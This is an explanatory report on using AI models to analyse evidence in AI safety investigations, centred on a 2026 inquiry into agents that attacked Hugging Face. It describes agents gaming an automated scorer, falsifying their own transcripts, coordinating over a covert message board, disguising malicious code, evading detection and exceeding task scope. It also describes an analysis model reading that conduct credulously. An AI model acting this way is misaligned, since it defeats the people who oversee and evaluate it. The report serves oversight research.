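# Using AI models to read and verify evidence in safety investigations: how reliable they are and how to check them

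## What an AI model does when it reads evidence for an investigation

When an AI system causes an incident, investigators start from the written record of what it did. Most of these systems are agents, programs in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and using the result to choose the next one. The record of one agent's run, called a transcript, contains its actions, their results and, if the developer kept it, the chain of thought, which is the text in which the model reasons before it acts. A single incident can produce thousands of transcripts and messages, and investigators then have other AI models do much of the reading.

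Investigators use AI models to read evidence because there can be too much for people to read. Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. OpenAI equates 100 tokens with about 75 English words, so a million-token transcript is about 750,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 hours to read it. A thousand such transcripts would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

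These figures are rough. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* gives a range of 175 to 300 for most adults. At the extremes of these ranges, a million tokens would take 33 to 76 hours to read. Much of the text in transcripts, unlike non-fiction, is also code, error messages and file listings, which few people can read at 238 words a minute with any understanding.

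The matter became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long.

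A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so a longer transcript has to be cut into pieces. Investigators often leave this to an analysis agent, an AI agent that searches, labels or summarises evidence for them. The analysis agent may pass the pieces to sub-agents, which each do part of the work and report back. In that case, the investigator receives a summary of the sub-agents' summaries.

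*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, advises splitting long transcripts into pieces because models tend to overlook items in the middle of long texts. But some patterns, such as an agent contradicting itself, are visible only in the whole transcript. The guide's worked example, a search for agents that refused their tasks, keeps each transcript in one piece because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

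### Five jobs

"Reading the transcripts" can mean finding passages, labelling them, counting a behaviour, interpreting motives or the order of events, or checking a claim against its source. A model may do one of these tasks well and another badly, and mistakes in each task mislead investigators in different ways.

Finding evidence means picking out the passages that bear on a question. Dubois and colleagues ran models on 40 cybersecurity challenges and got unexpectedly low scores, partly because some agents had declined to perform key steps. To see how common this was, the researchers searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but when they read further by hand, they found clear refusals that contained none of these terms. If they had relied on the search, they could have attributed the low scores entirely to lack of skill. They turned to a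 language model because it can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words. But a model can also miss refusals, and because the results don't show what it missed, an investigator who sees an empty list may wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

Labelling means deciding whether a piece of text shows a specified behaviour. A model instructed to do this is a classifier, and running it once over every transcript in a dataset is a sweep. The results depend heavily on how the behaviour is defined. The refusal classifier used by Dubois and colleagues had four labels, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal, and reached 99% accuracy on 400 samples that a researcher had labelled by hand. When they reviewed the results, they noticed agents that gave up, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or that the computer environment was faulty. Their definition of an indirect refusal had not mentioned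 this, so they rewrote it. High agreement with human labels shows that a classifier follows the definition, but the definition can still leave out the behaviour that matters. For example, if an investigator defines "deception" as outright lying, the classifier will not flag an agent that misled people by omission.

Classifiers sometimes fail more crudely, by starting to carry out the task described in the transcript or declining to assess the content at all. If the software treats a missing answer as a "no", it records the transcript as harmless.

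Counting requires a unit as well as labels. An agent that tries a stolen password forty times can be counted as one agent or forty attempts, and a report that switches between the two can make a single fault look widespread. Dubois and colleagues relay anecdotal evidence that models may be more reliable at yes-or-no answers than at counts, and they note that models struggle to count over long texts. A cautious investigator therefore asks the model for a yes or no on each small piece of text and adds up the answers with an ordinary program, though any errors in the labels still carry into the total.

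Interpretation is harder because the answer may not appear in any single passage. Suppose an agent deleted a log file just after breaking into a server. An investigator will suspect that it was hiding the break-in, but the same command would look like routine cleanup if the agent had run it an hour before the break-in. A model that gets the order of these events wrong will reach the opposite conclusion, even if every passage it quotes is genuine.

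Some evidence suggests that models are better at finding things than at explaining them. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that respond to break-ins on computer systems, most models scored above 70% at detecting the entities involved in an intrusion, but "investigation and response quality" was consistently among their weakest areas. That category includes calibrated confidence and checking that repairs worked, as well as reconstructing the chain of the attack, so low scores do not necessarily mean that models reconstruct attacks poorly.

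Motive is also hard to establish, because the record often lacks the agent's reasoning. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, surveyed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs and results, but fewer keep reasoning or the permissions under which an agent acted. Some tools fill the gap by having a model reconstruct the likely reasoning from what the agent received and produced. An investigator who quotes this reconstruction as the agent's own thinking is misattributing the analysis model's output. Wang and colleagues class such reconstructions as inference, further from the evidence than a label or a summary.

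One way to test an interpretation is to act on it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes attempts to recreate real incidents with AI agents. When the main runs failed to reproduce an incident, models read the transcripts and diagnosed the failure. The paper reports that acting on the diagnosis then reproduced 39 of 51 such cases. A successful second attempt is better evidence for a diagnosis than plausibility alone, though it can succeed for other reasons. This test isn't always possible, because nobody can rerun an attack on a company's live servers to check an explanation.

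Verifying a claim means finding the exact passage that is supposed to support it, a procedure known as source tracing. It is needed largely because models confabulate, which means they state something as if it were in the evidence when it is not. Dubois and colleagues observe that models sometimes report content that is clearly absent from the transcript, and recommend requiring a citation, for example by line number. An ordinary program can then check that the quoted words exist, but deciding whether they support the claim still takes judgement. A model that gets this wrong does particular damage, because an investigator who believes a claim has been checked has little reason to look again.

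The choice of source matters too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* cites a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A model that checked the claim only against the headline would have confirmed it.

### Measuring the reader's errors

Suppose investigators have 1,000 passages, 100 of which concern a break-in. A classifier flags 120 passages, 80 of them correctly.

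| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant items that the reader flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 80 of 120, or about 67%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant items that the reader leaves unflagged, here 860 of 900, or about 96%. Prevalence is the share of all items that show the behaviour, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%, and it depends only on the material, not on the reader.

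Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 94% in this example, but a classifier that flagged nothing would still score 90%.

People can measure precision by reading only the 120 flagged passages, but measuring recall takes more work because the 20 misses are somewhere among the 880 passages that the classifier set aside. Dubois and colleagues therefore tell researchers to sample the passages set aside as well as the flagged ones. The sample has to be fairly large. Even though the classifier missed a fifth of the evidence, a random sample of 100 of the 880 passages would contain about two of the misses on average, and roughly 9% of the time it would contain none.

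The number of flagged passages is also a poor estimate of how many are relevant. The classifier flagged 120 passages when 100 were relevant. It wrongly flagged 40 passages and missed 20 relevant ones, but the total was only 20 too high because these 60 errors partly cancelled out.

The distortion grows when the behaviour is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 passages are relevant, a classifier with the same recall and specificity finds 8 of them and wrongly flags about 44 others. Precision drops to 15%, and a report that counted all 52 flags as cases would overstate the number of cases fivefold. Investigators who know the recall and specificity can correct such a count, but they cannot apply a precision figure from one dataset to another in which the behaviour is more or less common.

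### Complete, authentic, correctly read

All of these measures describe only how well a model read the record it received. An investigator also has to ask whether that record is complete and authentic.

Completeness is the share of the relevant activity that is in the dataset. If a dataset holds 90% of the activity and a classifier finds 80% of the relevant items in it, the investigator has seen about 72% of what happened, assuming that the missing part resembles the rest, which it may well not. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems capture an agent's local activity far more consistently than its exchanges with other agents, so a record can describe each agent in great detail but include almost nothing about how they worked together.

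Some evidence lies outside the agent's logs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, points out that a web page whose hidden instructions diverted an agent may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates. Investigators can also lose evidence when they prepare data for analysis. Dubois and colleagues filtered out unfinished runs, which is sensible for comparing test scores, but after an incident an unfinished run may be the one that matters most.

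Authenticity is a separate question from completeness, because a complete record can still be false. An agent with access to the files that log its actions may be able to alter them. It may also interfere with its tools so that the transcript shows a result that no command produced. METR found transcripts in which agents had falsified some of their own tool results. Even a classifier with perfect recall would not protect against this, because it would read the forged text as written.

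Investigations benefit from records kept outside the agent's control. Wang and colleagues describe logging systems that record an agent's activity from outside its software. One of these, AgentSight, monitors the agent's exchanges with its language model and its effects on the operating system. Outside records usually lack the context that internal logs supply, and only a few systems combine the two.

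It is also hard to tell from a model's output alone whether it read the record correctly. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that used an AI agent to conduct interviews and an automated pipeline to assess the agent's performance. The pipeline showed technical improvement, but for six weeks in the spring of 2026 the firm had no consistently recorded customer measure to compare it with. Later support ticket records also showed improvement, which supports the pipeline's assessment. However, the comparison establishes only the direction and rough size of the improvement, and the ticket figures begin on 5 May, the day after those six weeks ended.

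## The Hugging Face investigation: what the AI readers did and got wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal software store, and posted over 70,000 messages and files there. Much of this traffic was about how to trick the automated scorer into passing the agents. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR believes they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names an internal research prototype as the main driver of the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to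 the public.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI first invited them to its San Francisco offices for two days at the end of July, then for two more visits in August, six days in all. According to The Indian Express, they could study the logs only in those offices, and Cotra said they stayed until ten each night. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board.

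GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the investigators used GPT-5.6 Terra for one classification. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents Sol as the company's flagship model and Terra as a cheaper alternative. The team spent roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for running a model on its developer's servers, or about $300 per transcript. METR accepted the credits from OpenAI for free but took no payment.

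OpenAI also limited the team's use of the model to 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens (a guess based on METR's remark that they often ran to "many millions"), a single pass over all 1,300 would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest. On the first visit the team saved time by running its classifiers on only 10 to 30 transcripts.

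The model's safeguards initially hindered the investigation. OpenAI rates Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity and runs cyber classifiers, which are automated filters against misuse of the model for hacking. A hacking agent's transcript is the kind of text these filters are designed to detect. OpenAI let the team use Sol without the filters, which METR calls "crucial for our work". It also supplied a "rail-free" version of the model, as it had for an evaluation of Sol that METR (2026) published in June. Investigators without the developer's help would have had to find another model that would process the material.

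### From 1,300 transcripts to a thousand pages

The team's main tool was twelve sweeps, eight developed on the second visit and four on the third. An agent that runs for days can fill its context window many times, so a long transcript consists of many windows. In each sweep, Sol went through every window in the dataset and listed the most relevant or interesting entries, if any, that showed a specified behaviour.

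For each entry on its list, Sol had to explain what was happening, add a subcategory label if one applied, and rate the entry's importance from 1 to 5 and justify the rating. The team wrote the rating scale with help from AI. One agent, for example, wondered whether to report exposed credentials and decided that this was not its task. In the sweep for agents that tried to warn humans, Sol's entry for a case like this would include a short account of how the agent found the credentials, a label such as "considered but not attempted", and a rating.

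| Behaviour sought | What came of the sweep |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
| Communicating outside the main message board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Some attempts, no known success |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No major target other than OpenAI itself, on a quick reading |
| Large joint projects | Analysis largely unread |
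| Team structures and coordination | Analysis largely unread |
| Helping other agents without clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | A few examples, such as innocuous comments on malicious code |
| Evading security checks | Final analysis largely unread; examples come from an earlier run on about 285 transcripts |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts, and falsified records in at least 96 transcripts |
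| Manipulating the chain of thought | No evidence |
| Warning humans | Three to six agents considered it, none tried |

This design is better for finding evidence than for counting it. The instruction asked for the "most relevant or interesting" entries, so Sol could leave out weaker ones, and the number of entries it listed is a poor measure of how often a behaviour occurred. The number of transcripts with at least one hit is a safer measure. Dubois and colleagues' refusal classifier, by contrast, had to label every transcript.

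After each sweep, an analysis agent read the highest-rated hits and a random sample of the rest, including some from each subcategory. It searched some of the transcripts these hits came from, and sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. It then wrote one or more documents on how common and how important the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy examples.

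These samples came from the hits, so they provided little information about what the sweep had missed. METR gives no recall figure for any of the twelve sweeps. Measuring recall by hand would have been very slow, because a person needs about ten hours to read one window of 200,000 tokens.

The ratings also influenced what people saw. If Sol failed to recognise that a passage was important and rated it 2, the passage was much less likely to reach the analysis agent's write-up, and therefore the investigators. Sol selected, rated and summarised the passages, so a weakness in the model could affect all three steps.

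The messages had to be handled separately because the agents wrote in dense abbreviations that made little sense out of context. For each window, Sol picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and explained them using the surrounding text. An analysis agent then drew up what METR calls a "flawed but detailed" list of 56 kinds of work the agents were doing on the board, and Terra assigned each message to one of them. The team did this at the last minute and had no chance to check how much context Terra received with each message.

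This process produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, well above the number on the board. METR suspects that most of the excess is messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. It still considers the collection reasonably representative of the board's traffic. The collection may be good enough for charting how the agents' attention shifted from hour to hour, but not for counting the messages on the board.

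The three investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents chose most of these parts, but the investigators picked some at random and OpenAI's researchers pointed out others. The investigators also spoke to nine of those researchers in some depth. On the first visit, they had analysis agents build tools that made the transcripts easier to navigate and marked key events.

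The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, one person would need about 33 hours to read a thousand of them, without checking anything. METR often found the documents hard to understand, and the agents often failed to highlight the most important findings.

The investigators therefore left some of the results largely unread, including those on joint projects and on how the agents organised themselves in teams, both important subjects. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned about the agents' complex organisation only on its last day at OpenAI.

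The team's record of its own work also has gaps. METR's appendix describes several of the searches from the first visit and mentions "some other sweeps we no longer recall". Nobody can now say whether those sweeps found nothing or were abandoned.

### Errors that came to light

Some of the errors the team caught were basic mistakes about the data. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent made up several differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that searched all the transcripts for anything interesting found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims "did not hold up to scrutiny".

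The missing data was probably the hardest of these errors to notice. An investigator can check a claimed difference between two datasets and find that it does not exist, but a chart drawn from partial data can look normal, with no sign of where the problem is.

In the most serious known miss, an early sweep for deception did not detect that agents had falsified results in their own transcripts. The team discovered the falsification only in follow-up analysis, and added a sweep for transcript tampering on its third visit.

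METR does not explain the miss, but the way it searched for deception suggests two possible reasons. On the first visit, it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7% of transcripts contain falsified records, a random sample of 10 will include none of them about 48% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 11% of the time. On the second visit, METR searched all of the roughly 285 transcripts the team then had, but it looked specifically for attempts to deceive humans. Judging by their reasoning, the agents that tampered with their transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer, so a classifier that followed its instructions could have missed the tampering.

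The new sweep led the team to 96 transcripts with falsified records, just over 7% of the total. But it missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. METR thinks the agents' methods were often too complex for Sol to follow, and that gaps in the transcripts may have hidden other cases.

The true number is therefore probably higher than 96, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what share of the affected transcripts the sweep found. Assuming no false alarms, there were 120 affected transcripts if the sweep found 80% of them, and 192, or about 15% of the dataset, if it found half. At least one apparent case was probably a mistake. It seemed to date from before the message board existed, and METR now suspects that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or no tampering had occurred.

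All the falsifications the team found were small tests and easy to spot. This is only partly reassuring, because a more skilful falsification would have been harder for Sol to detect.

Another miss was a channel that agents were using to communicate outside the main message board. The sweep for such communication did not find it, but the sweep for deleted or altered messages did, because the two sweeps happened to overlap.

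The sweep for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten hits, of which METR judged three to six to be real, a precision of 30% to 60%. The wide range suggests that some passages were ambiguous even to human readers. None of the agents in the real cases tried to contact anyone.

METR's conclusion that agents very rarely considered alerting someone seems safe even if the sweep missed most cases. If it found only a quarter of them, the true number would be between 12 and 24, less than 2% of the transcripts. The claim that no agent ever tried to alert anyone is weaker, because one missed case would refute it.

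METR expects that most of the cases it counted in another category were false positives. Some agents left behind programs that sent information about the scorer to the board after the agents had submitted their answers. The team searched for these messages with text patterns that an analysis agent had helped devise, and counted 351. The count appears in a table of the agents' communication methods, but the caveat is in the appendix, so readers who see only the table could take the number at face value.

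Other figures changed with the definition of what was being counted. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. In a set of 1,300 transcripts, these shares would be about 260 and 650 agents. METR thinks 20% is an underestimate because the classifier applied its instructions too narrowly. It is safest to conclude that interest in tampering was common, without relying on an exact share.

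Terra could not reliably separate messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer directly. Some confusion was perhaps inevitable, because agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts in order to trick the scorer. So the investigators merged the two categories "to avoid false precision". The merged category is more trustworthy, but it no longer shows how the agents divided their effort between the two aims.

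Wijk told The Indian Express that the agents' code words, such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned", often caused mistakes in the AI analysis. An agent called itself poisoned if it had seen the answer to its task by improper means and feared that the scorer would disqualify it. The investigators themselves thought until the third visit that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent.

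Motives were even harder to classify. The team had analysis agents examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and tag their motives. The analysis agents tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting task solutions or other agents' transcripts. An agent could have several tags, so these numbers do not show which motive mattered most. When an analysis agent had to choose a primary motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

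METR had no time to inspect these classifications carefully and believes the two motives were often hard to tell apart. It still wrote in its summary of the incident that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer. This has some independent support, because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and so would have had little reason to look for solutions. The ranking of the motives is therefore plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it.

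The investigators could not always check the logs to settle such doubts, because they could read them only at OpenAI and did much of the writing elsewhere. METR acknowledges that it lost track of which agent had produced one of the passages it quotes. It also pieced together a message that the analysis had split in two, and could not confirm that the halves belonged together. In the same anecdote, an agent seemed about to sacrifice its own run for an experiment, but the analysis does not make clear whether anyone confirmed that it did.

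Outsiders have even less evidence to examine. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, citing intellectual property. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the parts they were unsure they had understood, but readers of the published report cannot check the paraphrases against the originals.

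### The authors' limitations and defence

METR gives three reasons to be cautious about its reliance on AI readers. The analysis agents may have made errors that nobody caught, their biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions, and Sol may have deliberately misled them.

Some of the errors that were caught had gone unnoticed for a while, which suggests that others may remain. Such errors would matter more for some findings than for others. OpenAI found the agents that had used the message board by searching its transcripts for a fixed piece of text, which anyone with access could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part, and the sweep included preparatory acts such as looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials. This distinction is easily lost in retelling. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)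 put "thousands" of agents on the message board, whereas METR counted roughly 1,200.

The ordinary programs could also have made errors. Analysis agents wrote most of the text patterns that sorted the messages by type, and METR is not fully confident that the patterns did what the investigators intended. The team separately tested whether its dataset was complete and whether its reconstructed times were accurate, so those parts of the work are better supported than the twelve sweeps.

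Bias is a subtler problem because a summary can be biased without containing a false statement. The transcripts record the agents' reasoning in their own terms, which included calling other agents "peers" and describing a plan as approved by "the board". METR found that Sol often adopted this perspective uncritically. For example, it failed to spell out that a proposed code change to a Hugging Face repository was malicious and deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that "the dominant thing was it was very credulous".

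The investigators particularly worry that Sol's summaries may have made the agents' reasoning and deceptive behaviour look better than they were, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. This exaggeration may affect some of the most striking material in the report, such as the accounts of agents that sacrificed their own runs for the group. The investigators could not always read enough of a transcript to verify what had happened.

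The model's tendency to play down deception makes it an unreliable source for the finding that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. That finding rests largely on an analysis agent's written statement that its scan had found very little reasoning of that kind. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their own monitoring had found nothing notable, but it was still under way and OpenAI was the company under investigation. Greenblatt's short summary for Redwood Research repeats the finding and mentions the scan, but leaves out the warning about the model's charitable readings.

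A charitable reading may also be correct. One agent considered a method because it would look "less suspicious", which sounds like an attempt to avoid human attention. An analysis agent argued that the first agent was thinking of an automated filter. METR included the passage among its strongest examples of evading human detection and put the analysis agent's objection in a footnote. Readers can then weigh both interpretations, which they cannot do when a summary contains only the model's conclusion.

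Deliberate deception was a concern because Sol was one of the models under investigation. Some of its instances had joined in activity they knew was out of scope, and METR feared that reading about this could make colluding with other agents more salient to Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected any. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that he had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysis agents this time, but he believes this will probably change.

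The missed cases and overly kind summaries could have come from a careless or credulous reader, or from a model trying to protect other agents. Carelessness is the simpler explanation, but the team's pipeline was not designed to tell the two apart, since nearly all of the AI analysis ran on Sol itself and the rest on a model from the same family.

Greenblatt jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", the slang term for low-quality AI output, because "we were so reliant on AIs to analyze what happened", as he wrote in a post quoted by Semafor. He told The Indian Express that the models were "a little bit sloppy" and that no single AI could read all the data, so each might form a wrong impression and pass it on.

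The authors defend their use of AI by saying that the investigation would otherwise have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The arithmetic supports them. If each transcript had contained only a million tokens, reading all 1,300 would have taken one person about 65,000 hours. Three people working 16 hours a day for six days would have had 288 hours, enough to read less than half a percent of the material. Without AI, they could have read a handful of transcripts closely but could hardly have traced projects involving hundreds of agents.

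METR says that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors and written more useful and better calibrated reports. Adjusting the prompts improved the results only somewhat. METR is therefore less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

The defence justifies using AI readers under a six-day limit, but it does not justify the limit itself, which OpenAI set. The team's understanding of the incident was still changing when time ran out, and Cotra told The Indian Express that it had "changed in big ways" over the six days. More computing power alone would have helped little by the last visit, because OpenAI had already raised the speed limit tenfold and the model was producing analysis faster than three people could read it.

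## The Hugging Face investigation: testing whether the record was complete

The investigators could not use Sol to learn about agents whose transcripts they did not have. At the start of the first visit, they had about 80 transcripts and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries on the board. Most of the entries were pieces of files that agents had split up to post. After the team grouped these pieces, the board contained about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. In its draft after that visit, METR warned that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how OpenAI had assembled the datasets or how much was missing from them.

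The investigators could use the board to test whether the transcripts were complete. Each message must have come from an agent or from a script that an agent had set up, so they could draw messages at random and search the transcripts for the action that posted each one, a procedure called message tracing. If they found the source of 60 messages out of 100, the transcripts would contain the source of roughly 60% of all messages on the board.

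Message tracing can reveal missing transcripts because the messages were stored separately. The transcripts come from OpenAI's logs of each agent, while the messages come from the storage of Artifactory, the shared software store that the agents had turned into a message board. If an agent is missing from OpenAI's logs, its messages are still on the board, but investigators can't trace them to a transcript.

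The search can also fail if the analysis agent running it is careless. A missed match is the safer mistake because it makes the transcripts look less complete than they are, while a false match makes them look more complete.

### The first set of transcripts

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", which included mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, its internal systems and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This method produces a biased sample, because agents that took part in the attack are more likely to match than agents that used the board for something else or declined to join. The share of attackers in such a set will therefore tend to be too high. The search is also more likely to find methods the company already knows about.

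One of the indicators was the board's address, so it is puzzling that a later search for the address alone returned nearly 1,200 transcripts. OpenAI may have applied a further filter the first time, or searched only part of its logs.

On the second visit, an analysis agent tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that had written and read them. Fifteen of the messages appeared from context to concern the attack on Hugging Face. The analysis agent found the writers of only three of the 15, which suggested that the dataset held records of about a fifth of the attack. OpenAI later searched more closely and found the writers of six.

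The analysis agent had therefore missed at least half of the matches. Six matches are too few to estimate its recall reliably, but the misses show why an untraced message needs a second search before anyone treats it as evidence of a missing transcript.

Fifteen messages are also too few to measure coverage. Even if OpenAI's six matches included every true match, the share across all messages could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with a sample of 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those to transcripts in the set. For a sample of about 300, sampling error alone gives a range of about 20% to 30%.

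METR puts the coverage at roughly 30% rather than 25% because OpenAI's search probably missed some matches too. This adjustment amounts to assuming that the search found five out of every six matches. If it had found only half, as the analysis agent did at best, the true coverage would have been 50%. On either assumption, the investigators' dataset lacked the origins of at least half of the attack-related messages, even though OpenAI had selected it for signs of the attack.

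This result changed the investigation. On 3 August, METR had proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, but offered to continue with the existing sets if METR could describe their limits clearly. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing sets, saying that reconstructing the full data would take substantial extra time. On 7 August, the team reported that its transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI sent back its own replication and invited the team to return and work on a more complete set.

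For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal prototype and 122 from Sol. Anyone with access to the logs could repeat it without having to judge what counts as an intrusion.

The new and earlier sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The totals imply that roughly 100 of the earlier transcripts were not in the new set, so the simple rule missed some transcripts that OpenAI had previously considered relevant.

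### Tracing 100 messages

The team then drew another 100 messages from the same week, leaving out files. It told an analysis agent to search exhaustively for the point at which an agent wrote each one, and to try creative methods if the first search failed. METR sorts the results as follows:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
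| Found the agent, but a reset had wiped that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably posted the message, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These rows add up to 101, but the sample contained 100 messages. In the text, METR counts six messages that were traced to an agent but not to an exact action, whereas the middle four rows contain seven. The most likely explanation is that one message appears twice. A background script posted one of the three messages that came after the end of a transcript, so that message would also fit the row for scripts. If it was counted in both rows, the count in the text is right and the search found the source of 99 messages.

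METR concludes from this that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity that week. The best estimate from 99 matches in 100 is 99%, but the exact 95% confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, extends down to about 94.6%. "Probably over 95%" would therefore be a safer description. Tracing 990 messages out of 1,000 would have raised the lower bound to about 98%.

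The calculation also assumes that every match is correct. The 93 exact matches are easy to check, because an investigator can look at the action and see the message. For most of the others, the analysis agent inferred which agent wrote the message from clues such as that agent's name and the message's content. Names were unreliable in this incident, because the board's founder and its successor both used the name PHASEONE followed by a suffix.

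Counting only exact matches gives 93%, with an interval from about 86% to 97%. This corresponds to METR's second, more modest claim that its transcripts contain "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board. The two claims differ because the dataset can include an agent without including everything it did.

Some transcripts stop early. The three messages in the table's second row appeared about half an hour, two hours and three and a half hours after the last recorded action of the agents that probably wrote them. Other gaps came from resets of the container, the isolated software environment in which an agent works. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and wiped the recent part of its memory and transcript, but left its messages on the board. Both messages in the third row came from one agent, which later noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some of its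 own messages.

The team also estimated the losses from resets another way. It measured the resets whose length it could judge, assumed the rest were similar, and calculated that resets had wiped 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. It then lowered the estimate to 3 or 4%, for reasons that OpenAI redacted to protect its intellectual property. METR calls this estimate consistent with the message tracing. But two lost messages in a sample of 100 are compatible with any true loss from about 0.2% to 7%, so the tracing does little to show whether the reduction was justified.

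The missing activity may also be disproportionately important, because some agents were deliberately trying to trigger resets, which could remove evidence that they had obtained their answers improperly. A successful attempt would have erased the record of the attempt itself. METR is relatively confident that none succeeded during the period, since the agents tried hard and failed many times, but the transcripts alone could not have ruled out a success.

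The 95% figure refers to messages, not agents, and agents that posted often were more likely to appear in the sample. If 100 agents with five messages each were missing from the dataset, their 500 messages would be less than 1% of the total of about 63,000. A sample of 100 messages would include none of those 500 about 45% of the time. An agent that read the board and acted on what it found but never posted could not appear in the sample.

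The test also cannot detect activity that left no message on this board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. METR found this estimate consistent with its own understanding but did not investigate it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. The team's sweeps suggested that such channels carried only a small minority of the communication, but those sweeps had already missed one channel.

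The board's storage also contained about 18.8 million entries that did not begin with "zz". The investigators did not work with these directly but examined them with the help of an OpenAI researcher. They concluded that the entries did not look like intentional messages, though most seemed related to cheating on cyber tasks.

Sampling the board's messages also cannot reveal any that were deleted. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, and it has said that by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights over the system running Artifactory. They could then have altered or removed messages fairly easily. METR considers this unlikely because it saw no successful deletion and little reason for the agents to want one, but it had no transcripts from those later days. A useful check would be to take posts that the transcripts show as successful and look for them on the board.

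### Putting times on the agents' actions

Even a complete set of transcripts would not have shown which of two agents acted first, because OpenAI's transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The company said it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing power, so the team estimated them.

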